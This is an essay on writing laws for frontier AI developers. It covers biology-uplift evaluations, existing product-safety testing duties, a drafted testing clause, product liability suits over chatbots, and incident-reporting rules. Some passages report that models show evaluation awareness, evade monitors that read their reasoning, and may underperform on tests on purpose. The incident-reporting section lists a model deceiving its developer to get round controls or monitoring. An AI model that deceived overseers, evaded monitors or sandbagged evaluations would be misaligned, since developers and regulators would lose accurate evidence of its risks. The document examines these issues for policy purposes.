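Before testing whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus, evaluators have to decide who that someone is. METR compared the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. Eleven of the policies name biological or chemical weapons as a threat, but the companies have different people in mind. Anthropic's lower threshold concerned people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, while its higher one concerned state weapons programmes that already employ experts. A trial on undergraduates would be a reasonable test of the lower threshold but useless for the higher one.

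The evaluators then have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them. Evaluators therefore use a version without the refusal training, give it tools and repeated attempts, and learn how to prompt it well. Under the EU Code they may also need the model's written reasoning and its activations, which are the network's internal signals. On some of its biology tests, OpenAI instead counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have done.

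A high score is still not enough, because the person might have managed just as well with a search engine. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra success that the model provides, which requires a comparison group without the model. OpenAI's policy compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots. Google DeepMind compares against a baseline without generative AI.

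Finally, somebody has to decide how much uplift calls for action. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a known threat, and requires safeguards before release. It rates a model "Critical" if, for example, the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and then requires safeguards even during development. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model that November, as High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not define "meaningful" with a number. METR reports that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas most of the other companies prefer descriptions and judgement.

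### General laws that already require testing

For decades, legislators have required other industries to look for danger, and they did so in four well-known laws without describing each test in the statute.

| Law | Who must test or analyse | Hazards | Before which event |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 6 | Designers, makers, importers and suppliers of articles and substances for use at work | Risks to health and safety when people at work use or handle them | None named; the article must be safe whenever someone at work uses it |
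| The same Act, section 3, with regulations of 1999 | Employers | Risks to outsiders from the employer's business | None; the duty is continuous |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturers of consumer products | Risks to consumers in normal or reasonably foreseeable use | First supply on the EU market |
| US Clean Air Act, section 112(r)(1) | Operators of sites with extremely hazardous substances | Accidental releases into the air | None; the duty lasts while the substance is on site |
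| US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 4 | Makers and processors of a chemical that the regulator selects | Effects on health or the environment that the regulator specifies | A deadline in the order |

Section 6 of the UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* comes closest to a general duty to test. Anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work must arrange whatever testing is needed to ensure that it is safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out "any necessary research" to discover and reduce risks. This research duty is valuable for AI because it covers dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. However, a company may rely on another's tests where that is reasonable, and may disregard a danger if it shows that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

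Section 6 was nevertheless written with factories in mind, and later extended to fairground rides. An "article for use at work" means plant, which the law firm Pinsent Masons defines as any machinery, equipment or appliance. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the section applies only where more specific product safety law does not. A court might accept that an AI model on an office computer is equipment. But the section covers dangers that arise while a person at work is using the article, so it would not cover someone using a model at home to build a weapon.

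Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people other than their employees to risks to their health or safety. SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview* explains that the duty to assess risks comes from separate 1999 regulations, not from the Act itself. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over legionella bacteria in its cooling towers, and held that the prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. So section 3 could apply to an AI laboratory before any harm occurs. But a court would first have to accept that a customer's crime is a risk created by the way the laboratory runs its business, and no court appears to have ruled on that.

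The EU's General Product Safety Regulation is the clearest about timing. A manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis before placing a product on the market, and must keep the technical file for ten years in case the authorities ask for it (EUR-Lex, consolidated text of *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The regulation does not require any particular test. A "product" is any item that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it, and the safety assessment must take account of any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

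A public chatbot could well fit those words. But the regulation defines safety by the risk to consumers, so it is poorly suited to a chatbot that is harmless to its user but helps that user poison strangers. It also does not cover a model that the developer keeps in-house, because that model never reaches the market. Nor does it apply where more specific EU law regulates the same risk, as the AI Act now does for the largest models.

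Congress added the general duty clause to the Clean Air Act in 1990, six years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Operators must identify the hazards of an accidental release using "appropriate hazard assessment techniques", then design and maintain a safe site. The duty covers any quantity of an officially listed substance or of any other extremely hazardous one. To decide what is appropriate, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks at industry codes and what similar plants do. The clause takes its scope from an older workplace duty that covers only recognised hazards, so an operator has a fair defence if nobody in the industry had recognised the danger.

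Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the regulator designs the test. Since 2016 the EPA has been able to order a company to test a chemical, and the order must set out the method and a deadline. The original 1976 law required the agency to have evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, or that many people were exposed to it, before it could demand more evidence. It can now also order tests when it needs the results for a risk evaluation, but it must still justify them. In 2024 a federal appeals court set aside an order to test a solvent on birds because the agency had not supported it with evidence on the public record.

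### A neutral clause and a biology evaluation

The best parts of these laws fit into a fairly short clause, given below. Its research duty comes from section 6, its timing from the EU regulation, and its 50-person threshold and coverage of in-house use from California.

> (1) Anyone who develops a product in the course of a business must do the testing and research reasonably necessary to discover whether the product could, by its own operation or through anyone's use of it, contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident.
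>
> (2) They must do this before first supplying the product or first using it in the business, and again after any substantial modification, and must record their methods and results.
>
> (3) They may rely on someone else's tests where that is reasonable.

Suppose a developer has just finished a general-purpose model and must decide whether to run the virus evaluation. The words "in anybody's hands" cover harm caused by a customer, which the existing laws handle badly. The developer could hardly argue that nobody expected biological misuse, since nearly every company's policy names it.

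How much testing is "reasonably necessary" is much less clear. British courts judge what is reasonably practicable by weighing a risk against the cost of removing it, and they excuse the company only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. If an untested model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing 50 deaths, the expected loss is £10,000, which is less than the cost of a laboratory trial. At the same odds, the expected loss from a pandemic that kills a million people is £200 million, which is more than the cost of many trials. The clause covers both cases, and nobody has a defensible estimate of the odds for either.

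Models that a developer never releases cause a different problem because an AI model, unlike a drill, has no clear point at which it is finished. Engineers question a model throughout its training, and each saved copy differs a little from the last. Read strictly, paragraph (2) would require an evaluation before the first question, which is impossible because the evaluation consists of asking questions. A looser reading would let a company run thousands of agents on a model that it still called unfinished. The timing can be made workable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, not what it could help someone do, but a developer could run a biology test at the same point.

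The clause handles dangers with no settled test better than one might expect, because it requires the developer to do research as well as testing. OpenAI faced this situation with GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an experiment in which the model had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work. The model altered the DNA of three harmless organisms, operated instruments and recovered from mistakes. OpenAI said it had no threshold yet for what would count as concerning. It also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without guardrails would volunteer ideas for new biological threats, and they judged it weak at this. Both exercises would probably count as research under the neutral clause, so OpenAI would have complied without learning whether the simulation result was alarming.

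A stricter clause would not have produced the missing threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, stated that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. A power like the EPA's to order a particular test when it becomes available would help more than stricter wording in the general duty.

The clause also covers many other products. A benchtop DNA synthesiser, which prints genetic material to order, could contribute to a mass killing, and it seems right that its maker should check whether it will print the genes of a dangerous virus. The duty is harder to justify for compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into a form that a computer can run. People who write malicious software use them too, so if an attack on a hospital network killed more than 50 people, the compiler would have contributed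 materially. The clause could also cover lorries, fertiliser and laboratory glassware.

The obvious repair is to make the duty depend on how much danger a product adds. If the test in paragraph (1) were whether the product could contribute "materially more than products already in general use", the compiler's maker could stop after a short memo, since a new release gives an attacker almost nothing that the old one did not. The test would also exclude the lorry and the fertiliser but still cover a DNA synthesiser with a new ability. This is the uplift test in general words, and California's exclusion for publicly available information has much the same effect.

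For AI, however, the repair allows small increases in risk to add up to a large one. Suppose that each generation of models makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the generation before. After six generations the novice is nearly five times as likely to succeed (1.3^6 is about 4.8), even though no model was much more helpful to the novice than those already on the market. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because its baseline is fixed.

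### How specific a valid test has to be

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hazardous laboratory skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

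The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included unnecessary items. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did slightly better on other measures. It succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and was further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

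Under the neutral clause, a developer could cite the trial's completion rates and report no uplift, while a regulator could cite the steps and report some, and both would be using the trial correctly. The completion rates are also weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

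The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of measure. Many models already outperform experts on written biology tests, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, but the neutral clause needs such an estimate because it covers what the product could do in anybody's hands.

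This kind of study also takes too long for a company to repeat before every release. The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In practice, then, a duty to test before supply is a duty to run quicker tests that somebody has checked against slower ones. Judged by the quick written tests, the danger would have looked far greater than it did in the laboratory.

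Another difficulty is that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In the safety overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In an earlier research post, OpenAI wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) raises the same concern, warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

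Those findings concern behaviour, such as whether a model breaks rules when its context suggests that nobody is watching. A capability test would be wrong for a different reason, if the model deliberately performed badly. When GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, worried about this, though more about such behaviour in general than about these scores. A small drop is weak evidence of this, because scores can fall for many ordinary reasons. Still, a developer that relies on a low score now has to show that the model performed as well as it could.

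The law has dealt with a product that detects its own test before. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to cut their pollution only while it lasted, and American law already forbade such "defeat devices". Engineers at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI asked for evaluation awareness. The drafter can treat the two alike, because what matters is whether the result holds outside the test. A fourth paragraph can therefore stay neutral:

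> (4) The tests must show how the product performs in real use, even if the product can detect that someone is testing it.

### What the clause has to add for AI

With the comparison added to paragraph (1), the clause covers harm by customers and requires research where no test exists. Paragraph (4) deals with a product that behaves differently under test. The comparison itself remains unsolved, because no general wording seems to work for both compilers and AI models. If the law compares each product with its rivals, each AI developer can point to the others. If it compares having the product with having no product of that kind, compilers are covered again, since a programmer without a compiler can do very little.

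A drafter might add a delay, comparing each product with what was in general use five years earlier. In 2026 the baseline year would be 2021, the year OpenAI chose. By 2028 the baseline would include GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and it would then rise with every generation of models. The delay would keep the comparison useful for a few years without naming AI, and may be worth having in a statute that the legislature intends to review.

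A lasting repair needs one sentence that names the technology:

> (5) If the product is a general-purpose AI model, the developer must test it without its safeguards before anyone uses it for work other than training and testing it, and must compare the results with what the same people could do without any AI model.

Comparing with no AI model at all stops the baseline from rising and leaves compilers and lorries under the ordinary rule. The timing settles when in-house use begins, since a developer can distinguish asking a model questions to check its training from putting it to work on the company's software. Some companies would object that they use half-trained models to help train the next one. Under this wording that counts as work, which seems right because such a model can already do damage.

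Testing without safeguards would make little sense as a general rule, since running a chainsaw with its guard removed teaches testers little. It makes sense for AI because stolen weights run without the developer's filters, and a thief can often train away the model's refusals too. Turner's account of GPT-6.2 and the Hong trial both show that evaluators can already test models with at least some protections off.

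Paragraph (5) has no compute or revenue threshold, so on its face it applies to a student who starts a business with a small model. Paragraph (3) keeps the burden light, because the student can rely on published tests of a more capable model that was found to be safe. If the only comparable models were found to be dangerous, the student would have to test, which a law with a compute threshold like California's would never require. The wording also leaves open how much uplift is too much and which quick tests are good enough. A regulator or standards body can revise those answers far more often than a legislature can.

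## What product liability gives developers reason to test

A legislature would have to enact a general testing clause, but liability law is already in force and mostly doesn't name specific technologies. It makes companies pay for certain injuries, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers before its customers find them, even though the law doesn't require testing. Frontier developers have this incentive too, but it is weakest for the largest potential harms.

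### How a damages claim becomes a reason to test

The broadest claim is negligence. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis restates the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". American judges often decide what ordinary care requires with a formula from a 1947 barge case, under which a defendant was careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $2 million evaluation would have revealed a fault with a 1% chance of causing $500 million in injuries. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the evaluation was careless, provided the developer would have fixed the fault. For frontier AI, a jury would have to guess the probability of harm.

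A plaintiff can also challenge the product's design. Depending on the state, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer design. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The National Law Review notes that developers may resist such claims because nobody can trace an answer to a particular piece of programming. Plaintiffs can fairly respond by criticising the safeguards around the model, because whether a developer could have added a filter that ends a conversation about suicide is an ordinary engineering question.

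Liability for failure to warn covers dangers that the maker knew or should have known about. The "should have known" standard encourages testing because a company cannot escape liability simply by not looking for dangers. But a warning only helps if it reaches someone who wants to avoid the danger. Telling a user who is planning a poisoning that a model might help them make a nerve agent does not protect the intended victims.

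In many American states, the duty to warn continues after the sale. Under the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, this duty depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people to warn, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can usually identify and reach its users, and can also change the model. A company that has published its model's weights may not know who has a copy.

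### Whether a chatbot is a product

Negligence claims can concern any conduct, but strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally applies only to products. The leading American decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

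That distinction helps a claim about missing age checks more than one about what a character said. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes the decision as part of a trend of courts looking at how a digital service works instead of asking whether it is software. Garcia also sued Google, which she accused of supplying a component, and *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses what that means for companies whose models run inside other firms' apps. Frontier developers that sell access to their models are often in this position.

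*Garcia* is still a weak precedent. Conway ruled only that the claims could go forward, and the parties later agreed to settle. Eric Goldman, a law professor sceptical of these suits, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". In February 2026, Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* found that courts had adopted no general theory of when a generative AI product is defective. The firm advises manufacturers, but no later decision appears to contradict its finding.

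Many more cases are pending. In February, the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order brought a group of suits against OpenAI before one judge. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, Courthouse News reported. Seeborg ruled only on whether the case had to wait for a similar one in state court, not on whether ChatGPT was defective. In May Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

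Plaintiffs may not need to prove that AI is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, although whether a social media platform is a product remained unsettled, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects AI cases to be decided on negligence too. He told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This is harder for them, but it makes the quality of the developer's testing a central issue at trial.

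### Criminal users and autonomous models

The disasters that frontier AI laws target mostly involve a user who intends harm. American courts hold a company responsible for someone else's crime only if the crime was foreseeable enough, and two lines of terrorism cases support opposite conclusions.

After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that an additive would have made it much harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 because the fertiliser was safe for farming and its makers had no duty to guard against terrorists who turned it into an explosive. In 2003, a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that the hijackers of September 2001 could not force open. The judge reasoned that hijacking was a familiar danger and that a cockpit door is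 partly there to keep intruders out.

A frontier model is like fertiliser in being a general-purpose input that a criminal has to misuse, and like the cockpit door in having safeguards against known attackers. A developer whose own safety policy names biological weapons would struggle to call an attack with them unforeseeable, though it could still argue that it owed strangers no duty to prevent one.

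Courts are now considering the question in cases about shootings. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The parties also dispute whether the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers, a question that *Garcia* left open, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

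The plaintiffs have a stronger argument on foreseeability in the Canadian cases. An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account over violent content the previous year but had not told the police. Edelson, a law firm acting for victims, filed seven suits in April that include claims for negligence and product liability (Edelson 2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September (Bond 2026). What a company learned from monitoring one user is better evidence of foreseeability than a general awareness that some users are violent. Using that evidence against companies may also give them a reason to monitor less.

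A developer might argue instead that the model caused the harm by itself. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The change is narrow, because a defendant may still contest causation, contest foreseeability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the model did, or show that someone else was at fault.

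AB 316 is specific to AI, and its definition of AI is about as broad as the one that AEI compared to a light switch. The breadth does little harm because the section only removes a bad excuse, and a light-switch maker loses nothing by that. The drafters probably did not need to name AI. Techdirt reported that a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, which doesn't mention AI.

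### Losses that the law does not count

Even a careless developer may owe nothing for purely financial losses. American courts generally refuse to award damages for them in negligence when the plaintiff suffered no injury or property damage, because one accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. When a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for about four months from October 2015, thousands of residents left and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. If an AI-assisted cyberattack stopped card payments for a week, shops that lost sales would face the same obstacle, though a contract with the developer might help a few of them.

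Liability therefore gives developers much more reason to test for physical harm to users than for disruption to the economy. False statements about a person fall under defamation law instead, where results so far are mixed. OpenAI won a Georgia case in 2025 over a false answer about a radio host (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). In 2026, a Delaware judge let a similar suit against Google proceed (Claims Journal, 2026).

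### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's rewritten product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), leaves far less uncertainty about software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, add that this covers AI systems and software that people use through the cloud. They also state that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. A court will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerously wrong medical answer counts as information or as part of the product.

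A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to be a customer or prove carelessness, so the directive fits misuse better than the consumer-focused General Product Safety Regulation does. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. But the victim still has to show the defect, and a court may doubt that the public is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to resist every determined criminal.

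The rules on evidence matter most for testing. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred; or
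- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can try to rebut either presumption, and thorough test records give it evidence to use. Skipping a test that the AI Act requires might also lead courts to presume a defect, if they treat the Act's duties for general-purpose models as product safety requirements.

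The directive's recitals also contain a technology-neutral counterpart to AB 316. Under this passage, if a company builds a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour", the company is still liable when that behaviour does harm. This wording works without a definition of AI because it describes the feature that creates the problem, and it would cover a learning thermostat as well as a language model.

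A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so deliberate ignorance doesn't help. But the defence protects a developer whose model has a danger that no existing test can find, and research into such dangers is the most valuable. Worse, a developer that invents a way to find the danger loses the defence for its later products, as do its rivals once the method is public. Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

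The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes or any data used for professional purposes. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. An attack that destroyed a billion euros' worth of power-grid equipment could leave the grid's owner with no claim under the directive, although national negligence law might still provide one. The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

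### The most a company can lose

Even if victims of a very large harm can win in court, a company cannot pay them more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. A company worth $50 billion would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so its own expected loss is at most 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. That is a twentieth of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by the legal economist Steven Shavell.

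The effect of product liability on testing depends on the size of the company. The table below uses the example of an evaluation that would halve the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and be worth $500 million to society.

| Company's value | Expected loss it bears | What halving the risk saves it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million |

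If the evaluation cost $100 million, only the largest of the three would have a financial reason to run it. Liability therefore gives the richest laboratories the strongest incentive to test, and gives very little to smaller companies that reach the same capability later. The savings in the table are also based on victims always suing and winning. If they do so only half the time, each company's saving halves.

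One remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer that must cover the harm has reason to evaluate the model before selling a policy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to American nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability to the insurance available to the industry. The paper acknowledges that the limit doesn't reduce the danger and that the damage could exceed the compensation. For AI, insurers would have to set a premium without any record of comparable losses, and a $1 trillion policy would be too large for the world's reinsurers, whose combined capital was less than that in 2025. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The EU could not copy the nuclear limit within its product liability rules, because the directive forbids national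 caps.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. In the example, the $50 billion company leaves $950 million of expected harm uncovered. If the same fault has a 10% chance of first causing an accident that the company can afford, the court would have to add $9.5 billion to the award for that accident to make up the difference, since 10% of $9.5 billion is $950 million.

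American law makes Weil's proposal hard to apply. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million in damage, Weil's award would be 190 times as large. Most states also require proof of something close to malice, so a developer that was merely careless would owe no punitive damages. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which experts cannot do with any confidence. Finally, the proposal is useful only if small accidents come first, and an engineered pandemic might happen without one.

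### When test records become evidence

Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down anything they would not want a jury to read. If a developer tests for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway, its test records are strong evidence against it and can support punitive damages, because they show that it knew. In the 1970s Ford's own crash tests revealed that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. Those tests helped persuade a California jury to award $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A November 2026 complaint alleges that Google's executives knew a new Gemini model was their most dangerous yet and rushed it out anyway, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers. The allegation is unproven, but it shows safety teams how their internal warnings might be used in court.

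The main reply comes from Kierans and colleagues, who argue that voluntary safety standards, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, already have some legal force because courts use them to decide what reasonable care is. A company also cannot escape liability just because the rest of its industry is equally careless. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat company at fault for lacking a working radio, although few tugs carried one, because radios were cheap compared with the cargo at risk. On this view, failing to test a model is itself evidence of negligence, and good records are a defence.

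The reply is convincing for dangers that everyone in the industry already tests for. A developer that skipped biology testing altogether would have to explain why its competitors hadn't. The reply is less convincing for a danger with no settled test, because the plaintiff would have to show that some test was reasonable, that it would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on the result. This is hard to prove when nobody ran the test, so a company can benefit from not testing. Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers that found thorough records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. But nuclear operators have a regulator who expects those records, so they cannot as easily choose not to know about a danger.

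A legislature could weaken the disincentive by restricting how plaintiffs use test records. Similarly, American evidence rules already bar accident victims from using a company's later repairs to prove it was negligent, because lawmakers want companies to fix hazards. A rule for evaluations might let victims use the results to prove a defect but not to seek punitive damages. Victims' lawyers would object that this protects a company that knew it was releasing something dangerous. Requiring the tests by statute is simpler, since a company that has to test cannot gain by staying ignorant of the risks. The EU directive partly achieves the same effect by presuming a defect when a company withholds its evidence.

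### What a lawsuit cannot require

Liability covers everybody, without a compute threshold or a definition of AI, but nobody can bring a claim until someone has suffered harm. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024. More than two years later, no court had decided whether the app was defective, and the parties to the lawsuit over his death had agreed to settle. A settlement need not reveal how the company tested its product. Victims of a major cyberattack or a new disease might never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

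Courts also cannot prescribe an evaluation in advance. A judge can decide that a developer should have tested its model with refusals removed, or recruited novices with a biology degree for the test, but only in a case about a specific injury, years after it happened. Until then, the developer chooses its own method and need not show the results to any official unless another law requires it.

The gap is widest for a model that a developer keeps in-house. American strict liability would not apply, because it depends on a sale or other supply to the public. Negligence would apply if the model injured someone outside the company. The EU directive goes further, because it counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer and applies from the first commercial use in the Union. A laboratory that used an unreleased model in its Paris office could be liable for the resulting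 injuries, but the same use in San Francisco would fall outside the directive. If thieves copied the weights, the developer would probably have a defence, since it never put the model on the market. Nobody could use a damages claim in any of these situations to make the developer evaluate the model before using it.

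## Writing the incident-reporting duty

A reporting duty can alert the government to a dangerous product long before any lawsuit does, and the report comes from the company, which usually knows first. The timing depends on what triggers the duty, and the state frontier AI laws mostly use a late trigger.

### What frontier developers must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

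- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

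The first three require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research group LawAI, read the second as requiring harm on the full scale that defines a catastrophic risk. If someone stole a copy of a model, however dangerous, its developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt.

| Rules | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident |
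| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois, not yet in force | 72 hours | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | discovers the danger |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |

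When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a laboratory robot injures a technician. The developer's logs show on a Monday that the model running the robot ignored a stop command, and investigators confirm the link to the injury three weeks later. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours would probably start on that Monday. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when investigators confirmed the link.

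California and New York require a short report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. New York's new office can issue regulations requiring further information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU Code already requires signatories to send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and to file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it, as Kodama and Chen explain.

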